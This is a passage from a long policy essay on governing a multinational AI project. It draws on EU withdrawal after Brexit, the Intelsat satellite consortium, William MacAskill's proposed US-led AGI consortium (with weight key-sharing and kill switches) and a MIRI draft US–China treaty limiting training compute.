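The members might do better to copy Belgium and leave the largest member whole. Decisions about training runs could require the consent of both the United States and a majority of the other members. The United States would have a reason to accept that only if leaving meant losing something it could not easily replace, as Flanders would probably lose Brussels if it left Belgium. The most likely candidates are Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and South Korean memory. The threat of losing them would restrain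 the United States only while it still needed them, and only if the countries that control them were prepared to withhold supplies together.

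## A legal right to leave: the European Union and Brexit

Smaller members that cannot restrain a dominant one may want a right to leave written into the founding treaty. Few federations grant it. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) finds only four national constitutions that expressly allow secession, those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Exit rights are more common in treaties, and the paper cites a sample of 142 international agreements in which 60% had an exit clause. The European Union (EU) has features of both a federation and a treaty organisation. Its members have had a legal right to leave since 2009, and Britain has used it.

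### Blackmail or protection?

In 1991, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against a constitutional right to secede. He warned of "blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation", and thought the right would raise the stakes of everyday politics, since any dispute could become one about whether to stay. He preferred to protect minorities inside the union, through federalism, individual rights and the courts.

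Easy exit can also discourage investment. Suppose ten countries plan a shared data centre that will take four years to pay for itself. If the host can leave after two years and keep the building, the other nine will probably spend less on it or build at home. The union then produces less, so members have less reason to stay.

Leventoglu and colleagues reply that without a right to leave, some unions would never form. In their model, two states produce more together than apart. Each year one state proposes how to divide what they produce, and the other can accept, cause a deadlock that hurts both, or leave if the constitution allows it. The more powerful state gets to propose more often.

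In an invented example, each of two countries produces 1 unit a year alone, and together they produce 3. In a deadlock, each gets 0.5 for that year, and if they break up, each loses 0.2 once. The stronger country proposes the split in four years out of five on average. If the weaker country can't leave, the stronger one offers it only 0.5, because it would get no more from a deadlock. The weaker country keeps 2.5 when it proposes, but it averages only 0.9 a year, less than it would have alone, so it never joins. If the weaker country can leave and the discount factor is 0.8, the stronger one has to offer about 0.67. The weaker country then averages 1.03 and joins, while the stronger one averages 1.97, almost double what it would have alone.

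The stronger country therefore gains by giving its partner a right to leave, but only if the loss from leaving is small. If that loss were more than about 0.38, the weaker country would refuse to join, as before. When the two countries have similar power, the right makes no difference because neither wants to leave.

Sunstein and his critics describe much the same behaviour, in which the weaker country gets a better offer because it could leave. Whether this is blackmail or protection depends on how bad its terms were before. A member that controls something irreplaceable, such as ASML's lithography machines, could use the threat to leave to demand far more than a fair share. The model includes no investment decisions and no departures, so it can't show whether the gains outweigh the costs that worry Sunstein.

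A written right to leave may also be worthless. Leventoglu and colleagues mention Burma, where smaller ethnic groups refused to join the new state without a right to secede. The constitution postponed that right for ten years, until 1958, and in 1962 the army seized power and set the constitution aside.

Ginsburg and Versteeg's *From Catalonia to California* compares constitutions and finds that countries with a constitutional right to secede are more likely to break up, but tend to do so less violently. Explicit bans are associated with less support for secession and less violence. Constitutional silence on secession, which was the American position before the Civil War, may be the worst choice because each side can claim that the law supports it. These findings are only correlations, and countries that already expect to split may be the most likely to include a right to secede.

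### How Article 50 works

Article 50 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* lets any member leave under its own constitutional rules, without giving a reason or getting permission. The member notifies the European Council, where the heads of government meet. Its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after the notice. Extending the two years requires the leaver and every remaining member to agree. A country that later wants to rejoin has to apply like any other.

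A departing country's government has no vote on the EU's side of the negotiation. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, set out the voting rules in *Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union*, a guide it published for Britain's exit. The other 27 governments set the negotiating guidelines by consensus. Approving the exit agreement required at least 20 of those governments, representing at least 65% of the 27 countries' population, and a simple majority in the European Parliament, where British members could still vote.

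The deadline mostly helps the members that stay. If time ran out, Britain would lose its easy access to a market that bought more than 40% of its exports, while most other members sold less than a tenth of theirs to Britain. Any one of the 27 could also block an extension. Britain's main advantage was choosing when to start the countdown, which it gave up by sending the notice.

In December 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Britain could cancel its notice alone and stay on unchanged terms, although the guide had called notification "a point of no return". The judgment, *Wightman and Others v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2018), required the cancellation to be unconditional and to arrive while Britain was still a member. Otherwise a member could cancel shortly before the deadline and later leave without giving full notice again. North Korea did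 this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal in 1993 with one day left, then announced in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day.

### Britain's exit, 2016 to 2020

Prime Minister David Cameron used the threat of leaving the European Union to bargain with its other members. He had promised a referendum on British membership, and in February 2016 they agreed to modest concessions, including limits on welfare payments to new migrants. On 23 June, 51.9% of voters still chose to leave. Betting odds had implied about a 30% chance of a vote to leave.

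Cameron's successor, Theresa May, gave notice on 29 March 2017. The EU refused to discuss future trade until the two sides had made progress on Britain's debts to the EU budget, the rights of citizens living abroad and the Irish border. The border was the hardest problem. Britain planned to leave the EU's single market and customs union, which would normally mean checks on goods entering Ireland, but both sides had promised to keep the land border open.

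May reached an agreement in November 2018, and the House of Commons rejected it three times. The EU extended the deadline three times, partly because its members also feared an exit without a deal. Boris Johnson replaced May in July 2019 and accepted checks between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom. After winning an election in December, he took Britain out of the EU on 31 January 2020. Until the end of that year, Britain followed EU rules but had no vote on them. The two sides agreed a trade deal a week before the year ended.

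### What leaving cost Britain

*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost in two ways. It first compares Britain's GDP per person with an average of 33 other countries, calculated by five methods. One method, called a synthetic control, weights the countries to match Britain's record before the referendum as closely as possible. By early 2025, Britain's GDP per person had grown 6% to 10% less than these averages, or 8% less on average across the five methods.

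Their other estimate uses more than 7,000 British firms, which employ about a tenth of private-sector workers. The researchers scored each firm's ties to the EU before the vote, counting its exports, imports, EU workers, regulation, directors and ownership. They then compared how growth changed after the vote at firms with strong and weak ties, controlling for the pandemic. This gives a loss of about 6% of GDP. It probably misses part of the damage, because firms with no EU ties could still lose business from customers who had them. In a revised version, the researchers keep the overall range at 6% to 8% by the end of 2025 and estimate that investment was 12% to 13% lower.

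The economist Julian Jessop disputes the 8% estimate in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*. He points out that the United States has a weight of about 61% in the synthetic control and grew quickly for reasons of its own. Britain's record looks ordinary next to those of France and Germany. This is a good reason to doubt the 8%, but it doesn't affect the comparison between British firms. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, uses a lower figure. Its *Brexit analysis* (2025) assumes that the new trading relationship will reduce productivity by 4% in the long run. An estimate of 4% to 6% seems fairly safe, and a loss of 8% is possible.

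Much of Brexit's economic damage came before Britain left. MercoPress' *Tenth anniversary of Brexit, UK GDP per head cost of 8%* (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Thomas Sampson that GDP was already 2% to 3% lower by the end of 2019, when Britain still traded as a full member. Young (2026), in *Brexit knocked 6% off the UK economy*, reports that Bloom and colleagues attribute about half the loss to shock and uncertainty and the rest to trade barriers. A union that settled the terms of departure in advance might spare a departing member some of the loss from shock and uncertainty.

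On average, economists had predicted a long-run loss of about 4%, so voters had a roughly accurate warning. Some did not believe it, and others cared more about self-government or immigration. An exit cost deters members only if they believe it is real and care enough about it.

### Nobody followed

Support for leaving the EU fell between 2016–17 and 2020–22 in every member state with comparable data, although some people had expected other countries to follow Britain. The Irish Times' *Collapse in support for leaving EU in member states since Brexit* (2023) reports these results from the European Social Survey. In Finland, support fell from 28.6% to 15.4% of those who stated a choice, according to The London Economic's account of the same survey. Euronews (2026) reports that 62% of people across Britain and seven member states now view the EU favourably, compared with 49% in 2016.

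The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine may also have made the EU more popular, but Britain's troubles gave voters elsewhere new evidence about leaving. Bocconi University's *Brexit didn't trigger greater Euroscepticism, but neither greater enthusiasm* describes Britain's exit as a benchmark for the costs and benefits of leaving, which ordinary citizens had found hard to observe. A prosperous, orderly exit could have made leaving more appealing, so the remaining members had a reason not to make it look easy, even if a harsher deal also hurt them.

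### A higher threshold: Nevis in 1998

Saint Kitts and Nevis is a federation of two Caribbean islands. Its constitution allows Nevis, the smaller one, to secede if two-thirds of the elected members of its assembly and two-thirds of its voters agree. In August 1998 about 62% voted to leave, so Nevis stayed. That vote would have been enough under the simple majority rule Britain used for its referendum on leaving the EU. Britain's own vote to leave would have failed under the two-thirds rule.

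A high threshold prevents a narrow and perhaps temporary majority from making a choice that is hard to reverse. It also keeps a member in a union that most of its voters want to leave. Von Hagen (2016), in *Fiscal Federalism*, warns that if only the high cost of leaving holds a federation together, citizens will feel coerced and support policies that obstruct the federation. Nevis has stayed in its federation without this happening, perhaps because it has its own government and wide autonomy.

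The EU could not have imposed a voting threshold for leaving on Britain, because Article 50 leaves that decision to each member. An AI treaty could require a two-thirds vote in a member's parliament before it gives notice, so that a new president could not take the country out alone. The US Congress passed a similar law in 2023, which forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But only the member's own courts and legislators could enforce such a rule, and they might not want to.

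### Why the EU survived

Britain made up about a sixth of the EU's economy, but it could not take the most valuable shared assets with it. The single market consists mostly of common rules and the other members' willingness to apply them, so Britain lost its full access simply by leaving. Because nobody had to carry out a punishment, the prospect of this loss was far more credible than the threat of force against the American South had been.

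Britain had also helped to pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. After leaving the EU, Britain lost access to the encrypted signal for government users and gave up plans for a rival system that would have cost billions of pounds. The European Investment Bank agreed to return, over 12 years, the €3.5 billion in capital that Britain had paid in, but no share of the profits the bank had kept.

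The other members still gained from staying. A German carmaker could sell in France and buy parts in Poland as before, and Britain's departure did not make any of these countries more likely to leave. The 27 remaining members had to cover the loss of Britain's budget payments, but the union could do almost everything it had done with 28.

### A withdrawal clause for an AI union

An AI union would have assets that a departing member could take with it, and it might offer fewer benefits to members that stayed. Its treaty would therefore need to settle more in advance than Article 50 does.

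Two years' notice would be too long when leading developers are only months apart. A leaver could spend that time studying the joint models while it prepared its own. But with only a week's notice, the others could not change passwords and encryption keys, move staff or find replacement computing power in time. The treaty could end benefits sooner than duties. On the day of notice, the leaver would stop receiving new models and lose its vote on the union's response, but inspections and limits on its training runs would continue for a year. Under Article 50, by contrast, the leaver keeps almost all its rights and duties until the last day. Cutting off benefits at once would make it riskier for a small member to leave a union whose centre had mistreated it, so the treaty could let an independent panel restore access in such cases.

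The weights are harder to deal with, because nobody could be sure that a departing member had deleted every copy. The treaty might do better to let that member keep the version it already has but deny it later ones. The member would then lose little at first, and more as its model fell behind. Alternatively, the treaty could let members use the model only through the centre's servers, much as Britain received Galileo's signal. The centre could then cut off a departing member within minutes, but it could also cut off a loyal one.

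The treaty would need to set a price for any chips on a departing member's territory and name someone to hold the money. Britain's withdrawal agreement is a small precedent. Under it, Britain paid to take ownership of the monitoring equipment that inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had at British sites. AI chips lose value quickly, so the price would need to come from a formula for their value on the day of departure. A host with billions of dollars' worth of chips might refuse to pay unless it had put down a deposit in another country before the chips arrived. Even if it paid, the other members would have money instead of computing power, and they might wait a year or more for new chips. A limit on the share of the union's chips in any one country would protect them better.

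The union could also be left with buildings it no longer wanted. The European Medicines Agency had a London lease that ran until 2039 with no right to end it early, and in 2019 an English court ruled that Brexit did not release the agency from it. A joint laboratory should ensure that its leases and electricity contracts end if the host leaves.

The European Commission let most of its British officials keep their jobs. They mainly knew how to apply public rules, whereas an engineer at a joint laboratory would know unpublished methods for training models. The treaty could end access to code for staff whom a departing member recalls, and offer residence and a job to those who prefer to stay. But recalled staff would still know what they had learned, and the departing member's courts might not enforce a duty of secrecy against their own national laboratory. A member that supplied many of the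 researchers would therefore lose less by leaving than one that supplied mostly money.

These terms would work best against a member like Britain, which was large but replaceable. If the United States left, no deposit it would agree to pay could make up for the lost chips and researchers, and the remaining members might have little left to share.

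## Intelsat and the plan for a US-led AGI consortium

In 1964 the United States was far ahead of its allies in communications satellites, but it agreed to share ownership of a global satellite system with them. It initially held a majority in the consortium they founded, Intelsat, but its share declined steadily. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends the consortium as a model for building AGI. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote that report with Rose Hadshar, published a plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" in which the United States would hold 52% of the equity.

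### Why the United States shared its satellites

The American government could have left satellites to AT&T, which carried almost all of the country's international telephone calls. In 1960 AT&T told regulators that it wanted to build its own system, using satellites at medium altitude. These satellites move across the sky, so a system needs many of them, plus expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T would mainly have served the busy route between the United States and Europe. President Kennedy's administration also wanted to reach developing countries, which it hoped to win over from the Soviet Union. The administration preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations. The United States was also losing the space race, and the administration wanted a quick success.

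In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to build a global satellite system with other countries. According to Forethought, the government had not consulted those countries and had given little thought to how it would share control with them. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before there was any international agreement.

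The United States did need some cooperation. An international body allocated radio frequencies, with one vote per country, and a satellite call from New York to Paris required a ground station in France to receive it. A country can use an AI model without help from anyone abroad, so it has less reason to share one.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight.

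### An American majority, with conditions

The interim agreement of August 1964 gave each of 19 founding countries a quota, which set both its share of the costs and its votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and Germany 6.1% each, according to the British government's printed text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966). Forethought's figure of 60.1% for the United States seems to be a slip. New members could together receive at most 17%, so their joining could not reduce the American share below about 50.6%.

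If the members could not agree unanimously, a simple majority settled most matters, and the United States held a majority by itself. But on 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. The United States could block anything on the list, but needed partners such as Britain and France to pass it. After 60 days without a decision, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

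Comsat also managed the system day to day, under policies that the members set. Any country could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed. The other members accepted American control in return for a promise to negotiate a permanent agreement, which the members hoped would take effect by January 1970. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

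### How American control declined

The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. Its text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). A country's investment was now based on its use of the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. Comsat's management contract ended in 1979, and an international staff took over.

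The board could approve a proposal with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second, so it had lost its veto. It had no veto over amendments either, because 85% of the member states could change the treaty regardless of how much they had invested.

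The United States could have blocked the new agreement, which needed the approval of states holding two-thirds of the quotas, because it held more than half of them. If it had refused, the interim agreement would have stayed in force. But unhappy members might then have left, and a global telephone system is worth less to everyone when countries leave it.

Forethought adds that American negotiators had always expected their technological lead to shrink. They cared most about having influence in the first few years, when the members would choose the type of satellite, and they got the geostationary system they wanted. American security also did not depend on Intelsat, because the military set up its own satellites for classified messages.

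The United States also had influence beyond its votes, because Western Europe still relied on American rockets. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) records that President Lyndon Johnson approved a policy that year on helping other countries with communications satellites. According to the Marshall Institute's copy of the text, the policy covered launches, and officials were to judge each request separately.

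In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told Comsat's president how Washington would handle European requests to launch regional satellites. His letter is on the department's website as *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. The United States would promise a launch only if two-thirds of Intelsat's Assembly, where each country had one vote, had first approved the satellite. Johnson saw only "the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States objected. The letter also shows that Washington would have preferred Europe to stop developing its own rocket.

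The new voting rules gave European governments a larger say within Intelsat, but they still needed their own rocket to act when the United States disagreed. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a French and German satellite, on condition that it carried no commercial traffic. Resentment at such terms helped persuade European governments to build the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

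### Did Intelsat last?

The permanent agreement required members to consult Intelsat before setting up a rival international system, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. The Soviet Union's rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Domestic satellites began to compete in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Europe's Eutelsat, in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan opened the way for American companies to compete as well. Undersea fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic, and a US law passed in 2000 would have restricted Intelsat's access to American customers if it did not privatise. Its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

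Intelsat lasted for 37 years, if lasting means adapting peacefully under rules the members had already accepted. It did not centralise, and the American share had fallen to about a fifth by the late 1990s. It ended in mild fragmentation, as members acquired alternatives until they no longer needed a joint system.

That did little harm because a rival satellite endangered nobody. But an AI union meant to prevent reckless training runs would fail as soon as a capable rival ignored its rules. The American motives in Intelsat are also a poor guide to AI. The United States gave up votes while its lead was shrinking, and nobody knows whether it would have done so if the lead had been growing.

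### A consortium for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's plan and a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill wants a project that no single country controls but that has a monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He is sure that many of the details are wrong and offers them for others to criticise.

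The consortium would have nine founders. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but MacAskill would leave it out of the founding group, hoping this would make it easier for China to join later. Intelsat had a similar difficulty. Taiwan's government withdrew in 1976, and the People's Republic of China joined the following year.

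| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to show that they were not training it to automate AI research. Non-members that obeyed the same limit would be "in good standing" and would receive some of the equity, access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all trade in AI and its products.

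The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those that would otherwise happen. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries influence over a few important decisions while the United States runs everything else.

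### Counting the votes

With 52% of the votes, the United States could win every ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include hiring the AI company, limiting what values it may give the model, deploying a model, releasing the weights, amending the treaty and enforcing it. The other members combined would have at most 48%, so the United States could block any of these decisions, including the response if other members accused it of breaking the treaty.

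Whether the United States could also pass major decisions alone depends on how the project counts non-voting equity. Under the draft treaty, votes are proportional to equity, and companies can buy equity but cannot vote. The draft does not specify whether their shares still count towards the total.

| Equity that counts | US share | Enough for two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | No |
| All except 23% held by companies | 67.5% | Yes |
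| Also excluding the 10% for countries in good standing | 77.6% | Yes |

MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, which fits only the first row. But "vote share" usually excludes shares without votes. On that meaning, the United States would reach two-thirds of the votes if companies bought 22 of the 23 points, or only 12 if countries in good standing could not vote either. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so if unsold shares did not count, the United States would have at least 67.5% on the first day.

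The only other check appears in the summary, which also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to consent to a major decision. The draft treaty omits this condition. If governments signed the draft as it stands and excluded the companies' shares, the United States could amend the treaty by itself. If the condition were restored, the United States would need five other founders to agree. The four other Five Eyes countries and any one of the four chip-industry countries would be enough, so the chip-industry countries could block an amendment backed by all the Five Eyes countries only if all four refused.

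Under Intelsat's interim rule, major decisions would need 12.5 points more than the largest member's own vote, so the United States could not pass them alone, however large its share became. The treaty should still include the headcount, because a rule based only on shares would let the United States pass decisions with the one or two partners easiest to persuade.

The list of major decisions also has a gap. It covers deploying a model, but not starting a training run or using a new model inside the project. If "deploying" means offering a model to customers, an American majority could put an unreleased system to work on AI research or military planning through an ordinary vote. A separate safety policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes, might restrict such uses, but the United States could veto a strict one.

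A smaller oversight is that the plan gives board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, but does not divide the 15% among the eight other founders. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2% and the Netherlands slightly under 1%. The Netherlands could then have no seat, even though it makes the world's most advanced lithography machines.

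### Who could unlock the weights

In addition to voting, MacAskill proposes that the project encrypt the weights and divide them, if the technology allows it, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Another version of the plan, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

In practice the project would encrypt the whole file with one key and divide the key among the countries. If any two countries should be able to recover the key, the project draws a sloping line on a graph, makes the key the height where the line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each country a different point on the line. Two countries can use their points to draw the line and find the key. One country alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through its point could cross the axis anywhere. If six countries must agree,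 the project uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

With a threshold of six, the United States would need five partners to unlock a stored copy, but any six of the eight other founders could unlock the weights without the United States. They could then run the model in their own data centres if each had kept a complete encrypted copy. The voting rules would give the United States a veto over releasing the weights, but it would have no means of enforcing that veto.

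American negotiators would probably notice this. They could ask for a key split into two halves, both needed to use it, with the United States holding one and any five of the other founders able to reconstruct the other. That is easy to do, but it would leave the other eight countries with a useless file if the United States walked out. Those eight would do better to insist on a key that any six of the nine founders could reconstruct, even though this increases the chance that a group of them would take the model and leave. The threat that they could carry on without the United States is one of the few things that would deter it from breaking up the project.

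### A switch for every founder

The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States seized the sites after developing AGI. MacAskill does not specify whether a switch would turn the chips off temporarily or destroy them, or whether one country could use it alone.

If a founder could shut the chips down and later turn them back on, it could use the switch for blackmail. Suppose a shutdown cost the project $1 billion a day. A founder with 2% of the equity would bear $20 million of that, and the others $980 million. It could demand a larger share of the profits, or a data centre, in return for turning the chips back on. This would give it more power than Rhode Island and New York had in the 1780s, when they could block the American import duty but could not stop the revenue that Congress already had. A government would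 find it harder to threaten permanent destruction over a minor complaint, because everyone would know that it would lose access to the model too.

A switch that any one country could use alone would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it, because an outside power could shut down the whole project by hacking or bribing its way into the least secure of nine governments.

Requiring four founders to act together would remove most of these problems. Under the headcount rule, four founders can already block a major decision, and if all nine hold shares of the key, four can refuse to unlock the weights. A switch that needed four would therefore only let them enforce a veto they already had. The four chip-industry countries could still use the switch without help from the Five Eyes.

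MacAskill concedes in a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* that the United States probably would not accept shared switches. He mentions an alternative from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This leaves much less room for blackmail, but it also weakens the check. If ownership followed equity, the eight other founders could destroy 15% of the chips. With computing power doubling every year, that would delay the project by less than three months. Even if they owned and destroyed half, the delay would be only a year, and they would have lost the chips they needed to catch up.

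The design of the switch matters as much as who holds it. If it works by sending a signal to stop, American troops could cut the cable that carries it and keep the chips running. If the chips instead needed a new code every week, approved by at least six founders, cutting the cable would eventually shut them down. But American companies design most of the chips that would have to check the codes, and a government that had seized the chips would have time to look for a way around the check.

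### Running the model on American soil

Encryption protects the weights in storage, but chips need usable weights to train or run the model, and half of those chips would be in the United States. Training changes the weights constantly, so six governments could not approve each step. Engineers at the AI company would need continuous access, and the three companies that MacAskill names are all subject to American law.

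Some chips can decrypt data inside a protected area that even the data centre's operator is not supposed to be able to read. This would make it much harder for one employee to copy the data secretly. It would protect the data less well against the US government, which could order the chip's designer to help, or hold the hardware for months while its own experts attacked it.

Once the United States had a usable copy, the other founders could not use their shares of the key to take it back. Running a finished model generally takes fewer chips than training it, so the American half of the data centres might be enough. The other founders might not know about the theft, because copying the model would leave the original in place and the United States could choose many of the managers and guards at the sites by winning ordinary votes.

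If the other members did find out, they could unlock their own copies. The United States would then have broken up the project without becoming the only country with the project's latest model. This is a real deterrent, but only for a limited time. The United States would still have the larger share of the engineers, and the treaty would have kept the other members from training frontier models of their own, so they might struggle to improve the model they had. Eight countries would also be running a very powerful system without common rules, which the project was supposed to prevent.

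The other founders could strengthen this deterrent by keeping capable teams of their own. They should also be able to inspect the American sites. The draft treaty provides for oversight of training outside the project but does not mention inspections within it. It also lacks the arbitration procedure and withdrawal clause that Intelsat's permanent agreement had. In Bednar's terms, MacAskill relies almost entirely on structural safeguards and provides no court for when they fail.

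### What the chip-equipment countries could do

Allied governments have more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, because American AI depends on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers. Germany also matters, since the Dutch supplier, ASML, gets crucial lenses and lasers there. MacAskill suggests that these countries could refuse to supply the United States, or threaten to supply China. They could also forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI.

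MacAskill adds more extreme possibilities if the United States tried to build AGI alone, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He argues that governments might do things that seem unthinkable now if they believed another country was about to leave them powerless. Allies could also start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that broke Boeing's dominance. MacAskill says this would need a longer timeline. In late 2026, allied countries are far behind.

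A refusal to supply equipment would work slowly, because existing factories could keep making chips until their machines needed parts or repairs. If an embargo took a year to noticeably reduce the supply of chips, it could influence a government that expected to need three more years to develop AGI, but a government that expected to succeed in six months might ignore it. Forethought similarly observes that Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers may stop being irreplaceable once the United States has enough chips to develop AGI.

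The United States could also retaliate. The Dutch company ASML builds an important part of its most advanced machines in California, and Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for their defence, so each of these countries would hesitate to start an embargo alone. MacAskill recommends that a group of democracies form a coalition before talking to the United States, as the Europeans did in the 1960s. That makes sense, because their leverage is greatest before the project begins. They should use it to obtain things they could keep, such as data centres on their own soil, rather than a promise they could enforce only by threatening an embargo later.

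The treaty's timetable makes this more urgent. Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. After AGI, the United States might be able to replace its foreign suppliers or do without them. It accepted fewer votes in 1971 partly because it expected others to catch up, and it would not have that reason if AGI had made it stronger. The draft also has no provision for what happens if the talks fail. The other members would be safer if the first treaty included an automatic reduction in American votes.

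### Would the United States sign?

MacAskill gives five reasons why the United States might agree to a consortium. Other members would share the cost, which he expects to reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by 2030 if current trends continue. Foreign researchers might be unwilling to help build AGI for the United States alone, and some of the best American researchers might also prefer a joint project. The United States would get a secure supply of chips and could keep them from its rivals. Finally, international checks would reduce the risk that one person or group seized power at home, though a president might not count that as an advantage.

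The United States would save less than its equity share suggests, because countries in good standing would apparently receive their 10% without paying for it. If the remaining holders paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost and receive 52% of the profits. Private investors already pay for American AI development, so the government could also let them continue and keep full control over what they build.

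The bargain's appeal would depend on what American leaders expected from AI. If they thought it would matter about as much as electricity, they would mostly care about the cost. If they expected AI to improve itself very rapidly, MacAskill thinks that they would accept a much higher cost for a secure project and that other countries would make more serious threats. He considers the first case more likely but thinks a joint project has a better chance of emerging in the second. However, leaders who expected AGI to bring enormous power would also have the strongest reason to keep it for themselves.

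MacAskill argues that other countries should join because they would otherwise have almost no say over AGI. That may be reason enough if the alternative really is a US-only project. But Hale found that federations with one dominant region often collapsed, and the United States would dominate the consortium in votes, chips and staff. The plan also gives most of humanity little or no influence. MacAskill admits that this is unjust but defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

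He has since become more doubtful himself. In another footnote he says he now thinks AI may improve its own software less dramatically than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people want. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an account of a 2026 interview, presents the joint project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the research.

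China could join only as a later investor. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision without help from other members. It would also have no share of the key and no access to a kill switch, and it would have to accept limits on its own training runs from a body in which the United States won every ordinary vote. China might well stay outside and keep building its own models unless the two countries first agreed on terms that bound them equally.

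## A US–China agreement and the record of two-member unions

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a full draft of an agreement that would bind the United States and China equally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that governments stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until people knew how to build such a system safely, which could take decades. The researchers accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

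They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore has the two countries lead a coalition that everyone else would be under pressure to join.

### What the draft would ban

No member could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's plan and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs within the limit would need permission only if they used more than 10²² operations. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

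Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and open it to monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small private owner could not easily break the main limit.

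A limit on operations alone would not be enough, because the number needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After four more years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would be enough to reach a level that takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

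### How rivals would check on each other

A technical body would collect declarations from members, coordinate inspections, and have to pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing. Each government would also run its own checks with satellites and spies, and all members would promise not to obstruct these checks. A medium-sized training run, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, could begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, had approved it in writing. This rule would apply in every member country, so either government could block such a run in Brazil as well as in the other's territory.

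Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, a scale that leading developers had reached by 2025. So a small secret site could break the rules quickly, but it would threaten the other side only if secret research had made training much more efficient.

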